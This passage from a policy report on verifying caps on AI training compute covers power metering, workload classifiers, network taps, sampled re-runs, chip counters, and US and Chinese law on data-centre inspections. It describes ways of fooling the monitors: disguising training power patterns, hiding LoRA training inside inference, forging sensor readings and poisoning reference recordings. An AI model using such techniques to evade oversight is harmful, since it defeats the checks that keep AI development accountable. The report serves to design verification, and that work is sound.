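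hidden operations ≤ [(e_high − e_low) × D + S] / h

Here h is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and S is the uncertainty about the energy used by cooling, idle chips and other overheads. Suppose each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.5 units of energy, each hidden one uses 0.5, and overheads are known exactly. The company can then hide one operation for every one it declares. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

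Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, a generation older than the H100, gave a worst-case bound on hidden work of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. A real cheat might not hide that much, but the researchers found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity while using the same total energy as honest work. The bound fell to 0.059 under the tightest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

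Even a fraction of 0.059 is a lot of computing at a large company. If it applied to the example firm, the meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 59,000 chips running at peak speed, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days.

An inspector can learn more from the pattern of power use than from the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power, exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so an ordinary billing meter would not work.

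The researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, which would mean about three a day at each meter. For longer runs, they combined evidence from many windows. They also tried eight ways to disguise the rhythm, and only large variations in the amount of work per cycle helped much. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of windows, but the program detected 87% of the disguised runs within a day, with false alarms in about 0.1% of runs. In a small training experiment, the same disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

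These figures come from a simulated data centre, because measurements of real ones are proprietary. A company could install batteries to smooth out the power draw, and inspectors would then need a meter on the batteries or between them and the chips. Honest work can also produce a similar rhythm, for example when servers process prompts in bulk.

Most training would be legal under a compute cap, so detecting a training run would not by itself show a violation. The rhythm shows that a large synchronised job is running, but not which model it belongs to or how many FLOP it has used. A fast meter would therefore be most useful at a building whose owner has declared that it only serves customers, because such a job there would suggest undeclared training.

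### Recognising training from the chips' behaviour

Another check uses software classifiers to try to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The classifiers use data such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. Ansari cites a figure of 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model, from Heim and colleagues' paper on cloud providers. That figure applies to cooperative settings. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested classifiers on users trying to disguise their work.

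*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tests a classifier that detects training from the readings of sensors built into Nvidia chips. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second and collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across all runs, including disguised ones. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on most kinds of disguise it had not seen before, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases.

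The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. This is less of a problem for a compute cap than for a ban on all training, because LoRA restricts what the developer can change in the model and the inference slows the training down.

False alarms may matter more. The classifier labelled about 3% of the non-training runs as training. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the example firm has to account for nearly 97% of its chip-hours in a quarter, so these errors alone could use up the small share that can go unexplained. Repeated readings would help only if the errors were independent.

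The other weakness is that the operator's software reads the sensors. The operator could invent readings, or replay old ones recorded during honest work. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-proof hardware if the operator is the suspect. The readings are easier to trust when a laboratory rents its chips, because the cloud company reads the sensors and the laboratory cannot alter the results. The two companies could still collude, however, and Google would be reporting on itself because it trains on its own chips.

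An inspector can measure a chip's power use without relying on the operator's software by clamping a probe around the chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier was 97% accurate at separating training, inference and non-AI work. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four disguises it had not been trained on. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect, with detection between 48% and 88%. This rose to at least 98% when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights. The four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

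Such a classifier may not work well on a chip it was not trained on. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to recordings from another H200 set-up. One labelled all processing of customers' prompts as training, and the other missed a training run hidden alongside inference.

In Kimpson's alternative, the inspector first records the chip's current while it does each kind of declared work, then treats any reading that looks different as suspect. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, under five kinds of disguise. It caught all 188 episodes of training inserted into declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

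The method depends on honest reference recordings, which can fail in two ways:

- **Missing work.** If the inspector forgets to record an idle chip, the alarm is on for 99.97% of the time the chip is idle. This is a nuisance, but everyone can see that something is wrong.
- **Hidden training.** If the company secretly trains during the recording, the system may learn to accept training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold was enough to make one hidden run invisible, and no alarm revealed the mistake.

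Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and afterwards do a known training run on the chip to see whether it sets off the alarm. This test run has to closely resemble the declared work, because in Kimpson's experiment ordinary training still set off the alarm when the hidden run no longer did.

An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared. The alarm also went off for non-AI work, and for a training run that discarded all its updates and so produced no model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a million chips would produce about 114,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it rests on a single false alarm, but any system on this scale would have to monitor a sample of chips or wait for many consistent alarms. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, and nobody knows how well the method would work in a cluster that serves many models at once.

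### Tapping the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telecommunications companies already use taps. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic.

Cankaya proposes adding taps to existing data centres without replacing the AI chips. Each tap would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the verification body. The company would keep the traffic itself or the means to reproduce it exactly. Months later, inspectors could choose some of the hashes at random and require the company to produce the matching data. If the company had altered its record in the meantime, the data would no longer match the hashes.

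The easiest place to put a tap is the link between a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the outside world. This suits inference, because the chips serving a model can exchange most of their data within the pod. If the taps showed that no training data passed between pods, the pods could not work together on a large run. A pod of 300 H100-equivalents alone, at the speed assumed earlier, would need about 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But it would reach the 10^24 ceiling in the treaty drafts in about 97 days, so this check works only for a high cap.

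The check also depends on whether inspectors can recognise training traffic in the data from the taps. Ansari reports that companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, using methods that exchange little data. The traffic from such a run could pass over a pod's outside link, and inspectors would have to pick it out from customers' requests and file transfers.

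Declared training is harder to monitor than inference because a large run spans many pods. Inspectors would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster network inside it. Cankaya expects that they could record only random samples of the traffic on that network. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

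Missing hashes, or data that doesn't match a hash, would reveal a problem. A company could try to bypass the taps without leaving a trace, for example by sending data by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jamming to hold such hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second, which is more realistic than blocking them completely. The taps and cables would also need constant physical protection.

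The proposal includes an optional memory wipe to remove any model the company has hidden on the chips. An inspector fills the memory with random data, then demands pieces of it back at short notice to prove that the memory holds nothing else. Wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its storage drives could take hours. The pod cannot serve customers during the wipe.

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet built the full system. Many of its components are on sale, but engineers still have to test them together against a determined opponent.

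### Re-running pieces of a training run

A tap can preserve a record of a computation, but inspectors still need to check that the record is true, which they can do by repeating parts of the work. During training, the company regularly saves the model's weights as a checkpoint and records which data it used next. Inspectors choose two consecutive checkpoints, load the first, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the second. If the two match, the declared work leads from one checkpoint to the other, and the inspectors can calculate the FLOP it required. They can test the total for the model by repeating this at random points and checking that the run's first checkpoint came from random numbers.

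A company could design code or data that passes these partial checks without representing the real work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open research problem. Re-running a declared job does not show that the same chips did nothing else. To show that, inspectors need compute accounting, with power meters or other sensors to check the total.

An honest re-run may not match the original because computers round the results of most calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya proposes that companies record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together, so that a calculation can be repeated exactly. Cankaya has reproduced inference exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters. The software is not yet efficient,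 and a frontier training run is a far larger computation.

The re-runs also need computers that both sides trust, since an American inspector might not believe a result from Chinese equipment, or vice versa. Cankaya proposes placing at least three small clusters, cut off from outside networks, inside the company's data centre. The company's side, the verification body and a third party would each trust one of them, and no result would leave until all three agreed. The clusters might fill as few as three server racks in total. A 2025 scheme by Harack and colleagues at Oxford also relies on a data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues list building such trusted clusters among the tasks that remain.

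Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can fail. The company fails outright if it cannot produce data that matches a stored hash. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the company may have lied about the work or recorded the wrong settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree with each other, the fault may lie with any of them. The last two outcomes need an investigation before anyone alleges a breach.

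### How many pieces to check

Inspectors could re-run only a tiny part of a company's work, but a small random sample can be surprisingly informative. Suppose an undeclared run takes up a share f of all chip time, and inspectors check m segments chosen at random. The chance that they hit the undeclared run at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If f is 5% and m is 60, the chance is about 95%. For the example firm, the number of checks depends on the cap. The table shows a hidden run that just reaches the ceiling within a 90-day quarter:

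| Ceiling in FLOP | Share of the firm's chip time | Checks for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 32% | 8 |
| 10^26 | 3.2% | 92 |
| 10^25 | 0.32% | 931 |
| 10^24 | 0.032% | 9,317 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chip time used for the hidden run, and only indirectly on the company's size. A larger company could hide the same run in a smaller share of its chip time, so it would need more checks. If each segment were an hour's work by one chip, 92 checks would repeat 92 of the firm's 2.16 billion chip-hours, although exact replay may take much longer than the original work.

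This calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that inspectors randomly choose which hours to sample and the company cannot predict their choice. Otherwise, the company could schedule its secret run outside those hours.

Sampling also works only if the logs cover every chip. If the company trained the model on chips it never declared, f would be zero in the logged data and no number of checks would find the run. An incomplete log from a declared site has the same effect, so sampling depends on an accurate chip count and reliable sensors.

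The third assumption is that a checked segment always reveals the mismatch. If a disguise hid the mismatch half the time, the effective share in the first example would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and 60 checks would find the run only 78% of the time. Inspectors would need 119 checks to get back to 95%. Honest segments might also fail to match. If 1% of them did, 60 checks of a completely honest company would have a 45% chance of producing at least one apparent violation. Both kinds of error make it worth considerable effort to re-run segments exactly.

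### Counters inside the chips

A counter on the chip could measure FLOP directly. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, can access them, so they offer little protection against a company that wants to cheat.

Stronger designs are still theoretical. One design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, to monitor everything going in and out and avoid counting the same operations twice.

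Even reliable counters would record only the total from all of a firm's activities, about 3.5×10^25 FLOP a day for the example firm. Inspectors would need signed records from the chips, or re-runs, to assign those operations to particular models. They could check for a faulty counter by comparing its total with the energy used and with the work they had re-run, but the power measurements suggest that this would reveal only large errors.

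Rival states may also refuse to trust each other's chips. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. American inspectors would have reason to doubt a counter made by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have reason to doubt one made by Nvidia. Cankaya therefore recommends comparing the results of separate devices, each trusted by one side, rather than trying to build a complex chip that both sides trust.

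New counters would also take years to develop and install. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough data centres had the new chips. If work began at the end of 2026, coverage would therefore become wide sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that the ones treaties need most (on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into hardware) are the least mature. Ansari adds that a treaty can rely on controlling hardware only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and that this period may be over by the time the missing technology is ready.

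### What could start now

The demands on companies differ as much as the readiness. Where the sources give no figure, the entries for downtime and cost are estimates from what the work would involve:

| Check | Readiness | Downtime | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and seals | Now | Little, unless inspectors open servers | Mainly inspectors' time | Computer halls and serial numbers |
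| Power metering | Now for total energy; fast meters need trials at real sites | Little | A modest meter at each supply | Electrical equipment |
| Built-in usage data | Now, if the operator is honest | None | Very low | Sensor readings, but no code or weights |
| Probes on power cables | Tested on single chips | Time to fit each probe | Unknown; probably needs permanent monitoring on site | The inside of servers |
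| Network taps | Parts available, full system unbuilt | Installation, plus minutes to hours for any memory wipe | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Network cables, with constant guarding |
| Re-running samples | Needs research and trusted clusters | Little for the working chips | Small clusters and storage for records | Samples of weights, data and code, inside a closed cluster |
| Secure on-chip counters | Five to eight years from widespread use | Replacement of existing chips | A new generation of hardware | Chip designs and signed logs |

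An early inspection system could combine chip counts, total energy use and usage data. These would give useful evidence about a laboratory that rents from an independent cloud company. They would give much weaker evidence about a company that owns its chips and is willing to forge the usage data, because total energy use could not rule out a large hidden run.

Companies could also start keeping the records needed for re-runs before any trusted cluster exists. They would save checkpoints, the order of the training data and the software settings, and deposit hashes of these files with the verification body as each run proceeded. Storing the files would cost money, but companies would not have to show anyone their contents yet. Once the trusted clusters were ready, inspectors could check runs that had finished years before.

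## What US law allows inspectors to do in a private data centre

Counting chips, metering power and re-running samples all require someone to enter a building that a company controls. In the United States, a treaty requiring private companies to file declarations and admit inspectors would almost certainly need a statute to implement it. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty is not binding domestic law unless its own terms make it so or Congress passes such a statute. Even if the treaty's terms made it binding, Congress would still have to create the penalties for refusing. A later Congress could narrow or repeal the statute, and American courts would follow the newer law even if that put the United States in breach of the treaty.

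The statute would also have to respect the Constitution. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) concerned two American women whom military courts had tried overseas, without juries, for killing their husbands. The government relied on agreements with the host countries to justify the trials. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits, and later courts have accepted this.

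The main constitutional limits on inspections would be the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Fifth Amendment also protects people from self-incrimination, but companies do not have this right, so they could not use it to avoid filing a declaration.

Congress faced the same problem with chemical weapons inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 governs how inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may enter American plants, and it is the obvious model for a law on inspecting AI compute.

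### From notice to entry

Suppose the 1998 Act covered data centres, and the verification body picked one of the example firm's sites for a routine inspection. The body would first notify the US National Authority, a role the Act gives to the State Department. No inspection can take place without the Authority's permission. *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code would require the Authority to send the company written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice would give the dates, the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the site.

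The notice goes to the owner and to "the operator, occupant, or agent in charge". These are often one company at a chemical plant but may be three at a data centre, and the Act does not clearly oblige the Authority to notify them all.

The government then has to ask the company for consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason" (*22 USC 6725*). The US government and the OPCW can negotiate a facility agreement in advance, listing the areas, computers and records that inspectors may see, but the agreement cannot limit the company's right to refuse. The government also cannot make anyone waive a constitutional right in exchange for a federal contract or other benefit. The same rule in a compute statute would prevent the government from using cloud contracts as leverage to obtain such waivers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell it cloud services.

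If the company refuses, the US government applies to a federal judge for a warrant. The inspectors cannot apply themselves. The judge normally hears only the government's side, and the test depends on the type of inspection:

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant needed if the company refuses | Administrative warrant | Criminal search warrant |
| What the government must show | The site has to report under the Act, and the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedure | Probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the Act |
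| Sites within reach | In practice, declared sites | Any site |
| Limits on frequency | For most plants, no warrant after two routine inspections in a year; for lower-risk plants, also a national limit of 20 inspections a year | None in the Act |

A judge who receives the right affidavit for a routine inspection must issue the warrant promptly. An FBI agent must then accompany the inspectors. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not accompany them, presumably so that companies need not fear that those agencies will use the visit for an inspection of their own. The U.S. Code makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse or obstruct an inspection that the Act authorises. Because the Act also lets a company withhold consent without a reason, this offence presumably applies only once there is a warrant.

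Inside the data centre, inspectors may examine anything related to compliance, including records and files. Unless the treaty requires it, they may not examine finances, prices, personnel files, research data, or sales data other than shipment records. They would need the shipment records to follow chips from one owner to the next. The logs of a training run at a frontier laboratory are arguably research data, so a compute treaty would have to list them by name.

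The company decides who takes a sample, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis. The export ban complicates chemical inspections, because the OPCW relies on laboratories in many countries. It would matter less for inspections of AI training, where the nearest equivalents to samples are checkpoints, logs and training data. Cankaya's proposal already keeps these in trusted clusters inside the company's data centre, so only the result of the check would have to leave the country.

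The limits on how often inspectors can visit would cause more trouble. The example firm could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days on a tenth of its chips, so it could do this between twice-yearly visits. A warrant also sets an end date for the inspection, so inspectors could count chips and examine records but could not leave a power meter or network tap running for the next five years.

The president can also reject an individual inspector, and no court may review his decision. He can deny any inspection that he determines "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The CWC gives its members no such right to refuse inspections. In an AI treaty, this exception could defeat the purpose, because a president could sincerely call any large cluster a matter of national security. China would surely demand the same power.

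### Why the company can insist on a judge

The warrant rules go back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). On 11 September 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency had picked the firm through its selection process, not because of a complaint. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant, but the inspector had none because the safety law did not require one. The Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three, holding that the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes.

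The government lost the case, but the resulting test is easy to meet. The government can get an administrative warrant without evidence that a company has broken the law if it shows that it chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the type of industry and how often to inspect each area. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still return unannounced. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the Constitution required no warrant for these inspections and did not allow judges to issue one without probable cause.

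This test suits a compute cap because inspectors would be sampling at random anyway, and a random draw is about as neutral as an inspection plan can be.

Delay is the bigger worry. Barlow turned the inspector away on 11 September, and the district court did not order him to allow the inspection until 30 December, 110 days later. He refused again, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until May 1978. In 110 days, a tenth of the example firm's chips could complete nearly four runs of 10^26 FLOP. Judges would act faster once the law was settled, but the first company to refuse would probably challenge the statute.

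Inspectors may need only a subpoena to see a data centre's records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of their guests for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court suggested that an officer could instead issue a subpoena, which is usually a simple form and doesn't require probable cause, and the hotel could ask an administrative judge to cancel it. An officer who reasonably suspected that the owner would tamper with the register could guard it until the hearing.

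A compute statute could use the same procedure for chip inventories, shipping records and training logs. These would be harder to guard than a book at a reception desk, because a company can delete files from its own servers in seconds. Hashes deposited during the training run would expose a deletion but not prevent it.

### Whether data centres could lose this protection

The Supreme Court lets inspectors enter businesses in a few closely regulated industries without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, the Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must limit the time, place and scope of inspections well enough to substitute for a warrant.

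The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. The majority in *Patel* counted only four that the Court had recognised in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels because it found nothing inherent in running one that poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision appeared to restrict the earlier doctrine on these industries.

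Supporters of warrantless inspection would have two good arguments. First, frontier laboratories themselves warn that their models could do catastrophic harm, while hotels are not thought to pose a comparable danger. Second, a new industry can qualify for warrantless inspection. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld warrantless inspections of mines and rejected the idea that only a long history of regulation counts. The justices reasoned that otherwise a new industry as dangerous as nuclear power could never qualify.

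The arguments on the other side seem stronger:

- In *Barlow's* the Court said that a person who enters a closely supervised trade knows what to expect and in effect consents. Nobody who built an AI data centre could have expected this. The only federal rule that required reports on large clusters lasted 15 months.
- Most of the work in a large data centre is harmless, and much of it belongs to customers who have nothing to do with AI.
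- The government would have to show that the scheme could not work with warrants. The 1998 Act requires them for inspections aimed at chemical weapons, so it would be hard to explain why training runs need less protection.

According to an analysis of *Patel* in the National Law Review, the decision may have less effect in national security matters. The government could therefore argue that inspectors do not need warrants, but a treaty should not depend on that argument succeeding, and drafters should assume that warrants will be needed. The case for an exception to the warrant requirement would be stronger if Congress required a licence for very large clusters and supervised the licence holders closely for some years.

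### When access counts as taking property

Even if an inspection satisfies the Fourth Amendment, the owner may claim compensation under the Fifth for a taking of property. California used to let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the farmers' property, even though the access was temporary. The majority added that a search which complies with the Fourth Amendment is not a taking, and that the government may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. Even frequent visits under a warrant or a licence should therefore not require compensation.

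Equipment that inspectors leave in a data centre is more open to a takings challenge than their visits are. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a New York law requiring landlords to accept a television company's cables on their buildings caused a taking, because a permanent installation by an outsider is a taking however small it is. Network taps and power meters owned by the verification body would be much like those cables. The Court left open what would happen if the landlord owned the equipment, so a compute statute might reduce the risk by requiring companies to buy and own the devices, which inspectors would seal and test. Compensation for the space might be trivial, since New York had generally set it at one dollar.

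The government could owe far more for disclosing trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can also be property. Monsanto had given the government research data in order to register its pesticides. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it, but not if the law had warned that the government might use or disclose it, because Monsanto had accepted those terms by applying. A compute statute that promised secrecy would therefore make the government liable if an inspector leaked a model's weights. Leaving out that promise would limit the liability but give companies a strong reason to oppose the statute.

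Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company can sue the United States over an OPCW inspector's actions, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress by diplomatic and other means. The company must then present prima facie evidence that inspectors took or revealed its proprietary information without permission. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim. If the government has to pay, the Act imposes sanctions on the inspector responsible for at least ten years. A foreign state that knowingly encouraged the disclosure faces at least five years of sanctions, although the president can waive these.

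With AI, such a claim would often be very hard to disprove. If a Chinese laboratory adopted an American competitor's training method a few months after an inspection, it might have got the idea from the inspectors, a former employee or its own research. American taxpayers would be insuring secrets worth billions of dollars against a leak that nobody could trace. Protecting confidential business information at the site would be much cheaper than paying for its loss.

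### Customers' data and encryption

A cloud company's data centre holds its customers' information. Inspectors might ask the company for records of an AI laboratory's work, or come across the files of a hospital or bank in the same building. Lu (2025) finds in *Compute Monitoring* that what the US government could make cloud companies report depends on whether the information is about usage or content.

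The government can probably obtain usage figures. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat usage logs and records of computing purchases the same way, because cloud companies already keep them for their own purposes. That would make a compute cap easier to verify, since verification depends mainly on such figures.

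Training data, code and weights are content, and Lu thinks they probably remain protected, at least when the customer has encrypted them. No court has settled this. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, argued in 2001 that encrypting a text is like translating it into another language, and that translation has never created a right to privacy. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection, in cases about the contents and location records of mobile phones.

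The Fourth Amendment restricts a company's search of its customers' files only if the company is acting as an agent of the government rather than for its own reasons. Most of the case law concerns images of child abuse. Online services have to report such images when they find them but do not have to look for them, so several federal appeals courts have treated their searches as private. A law that ordered cloud companies to examine what their customers were training would be much more likely to make them government agents.

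Even a voluntary system could raise legal problems if it was automatic. Lu describes a split among the appeals courts over files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two courts have held that officials who open such a file go beyond the company's own search, and two have held that they do not. The same dispute could arise if a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, which recognises training from a chip's sensors, flagged a customer's job as undeclared training. Officials might then need a warrant to find out what the job was.

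Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a customer's work so that even the cloud company cannot read it. To inspect that work, the government would have to order the company to build a way in. Lu argues that such an order would probably violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated encryption software as speech and the government may not normally force anyone to speak. Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function is not speech. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court could settle the question (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024).

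A compute cap could probably avoid this dispute. Lu expects a duty to report plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run, to survive a First Amendment challenge. Inspectors who need weights or code can go to the laboratory, which holds the encryption keys, and the government can seek a warrant if the laboratory refuses. This would not help if the customer were a foreign company with no US office, so the cloud company might have to make cooperation with inspectors a condition of renting large clusters.

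Bernabei and colleagues suggest allowing software on the chips to collect only a few essentials, such as whether training has passed a compute threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights. The threshold signal would suit a compute cap very well, but the snapshots would give the regulator copies of the laboratory's most valuable file.

### Foreign inspectors and export rules

Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Letting the person look at equipment also counts as a release if what they see reveals the technology. An American company that showed a Chinese inspector controlled chip technology in Virginia would therefore legally have exported it to China.

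Much of an inspection would not raise this problem, because serial numbers and electricity readings contain no information about how to make a chip. More ambitious checks would raise it. Inspectors would want to study the design of a secure counter before trusting it, and they would need a laboratory's code for re-runs, some of which might be controlled. The rules on model weights are less settled. The Biden administration placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

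The regulations already contain a licence exception for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a similar exception for compute inspectors would not be hard to draft. However, it would be hard to get the US government to agree to it. The Commerce Department would have to let Chinese officials walk through halls containing hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, while its November 2026 rule restricts Chinese companies' access to such chips even in other countries. The president could reject every Chinese inspector under a power like the one in the 1998 Act, but China would then presumably reject every American inspector.

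### The dispute over chemical inspections

Before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, lawyers disagreed about whether its inspections were constitutional. Critics objected that inspectors would search private plants without suspicion of wrongdoing, and that a hostile government's accusation could trigger a challenge inspection. John Yoo, a law professor, argued in 1998 that the inspections would violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, because international inspectors would exercise public power in the United States although no American official had appointed them.

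The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995, thought the difficulties were manageable, and several specialists in arms-control law agreed. *Barlow's* strongly supports their view on routine inspections, because it allows a search without suspicion if a judge has approved a neutral plan. The convention also lets a state facing a challenge inspection take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property, though the state must still give the greatest access it can.

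The Senate made a warrant requirement a condition of its approval, and the 1998 Act wrote that requirement into law. This answered most of the objection to searches without suspicion. It also weakened Yoo's argument, since only American officials can authorise an inspection or ask for a warrant, and the inspectors cannot force their way in. But the critics were right about challenge inspections. If a foreign government's evidence falls short of probable cause and the company refuses entry, the search does not take place, and the United States may be in breach of the treaty.

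We have learned less than we would like from inspections since then. OPCW inspectors began visiting American commercial plants in 2000, three years after the United States joined the convention. The limit of 20 routine inspections a year at lower-risk plants has kept the programme small. The U.S. Code requires the president to report every year to six congressional committees on the number of inspections, their cost to the government and to companies, and any suspected espionage or loss of trade secrets. It also records that Congress allowed the FBI to recover up to $2 million over two years, from November 1999, for providing escorts. That cap did not include spending by companies or other agencies.

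No member state has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody has used the criminal-warrant procedure for one. Nor is there a well-known court case about a routine search under the Act. The system may work, but the American chemical industry had also supported the convention and had good reason to cooperate. AI companies might cooperate too. Bernabei and colleagues note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify compute. However, he said this when no such agency could yet ask to see OpenAI's weights. A laboratory's consent also would not bind the cloud company that owns the building.

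### What a compute statute would need

Congress could keep the outline of the 1998 Act, including the written notice, the federal escorts, the right to compensation and the rule that samples stay in the country. It would have to change or add the following:

- The statute should make it an offence to exceed the cap, because a judge can find probable cause only of a breach of American law. The definitions would have to be precise. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the 1998 Act's broad ban on chemical weapons to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car.
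- Companies should have to file declarations, keep training logs and deposit hashes of them. The government could enforce this by subpoena, with a chance for the company to object before any penalty.
- Judges should be able to issue routine warrants as often as the cap requires, on the basis of random selection. For a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP this might mean monthly visits to the largest companies, unless reliable sensors covered the time between them.
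- There should be an administrative warrant for figures that do not match, which the 1998 Act lacks. A gap of 8,000 chips may not amount to probable cause of a crime, since it could be a clerical error. But *Barlow's* also allows an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a violation, and missing chips might well qualify.
- A company that refused entry should have to preserve its records and leave its equipment in place until a judge had ruled, within a deadline of a few days. Federal agents could guard the site in the meantime.
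- Any company running a cluster above a set size should need a licence. The conditions would include buying and maintaining sealed meters and taps, and writing access for inspectors into contracts with customers. The 1998 Act's ban on making people waive constitutional rights in return for a benefit would need rewording, so that companies could not use it to attack these conditions.
- The export regulations should contain an exception for inspectors that lists what they may see, with the federal escort responsible for enforcing it.
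- The president's power to refuse an inspection should cover only military and intelligence clusters that the government had identified in advance by size and location. Otherwise a company with powerful friends could ask the White House to keep the inspectors out.

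## What Chinese law and practice allow foreign inspectors to see

An American company can refuse to admit inspectors until a judge approves the inspection. A Chinese company has little power to keep its own government out, but it needs that government's permission to show many of its records to foreigners. An inspection of a Chinese cluster would therefore require a series of state approvals, and a refusal would nearly always be the state's decision.

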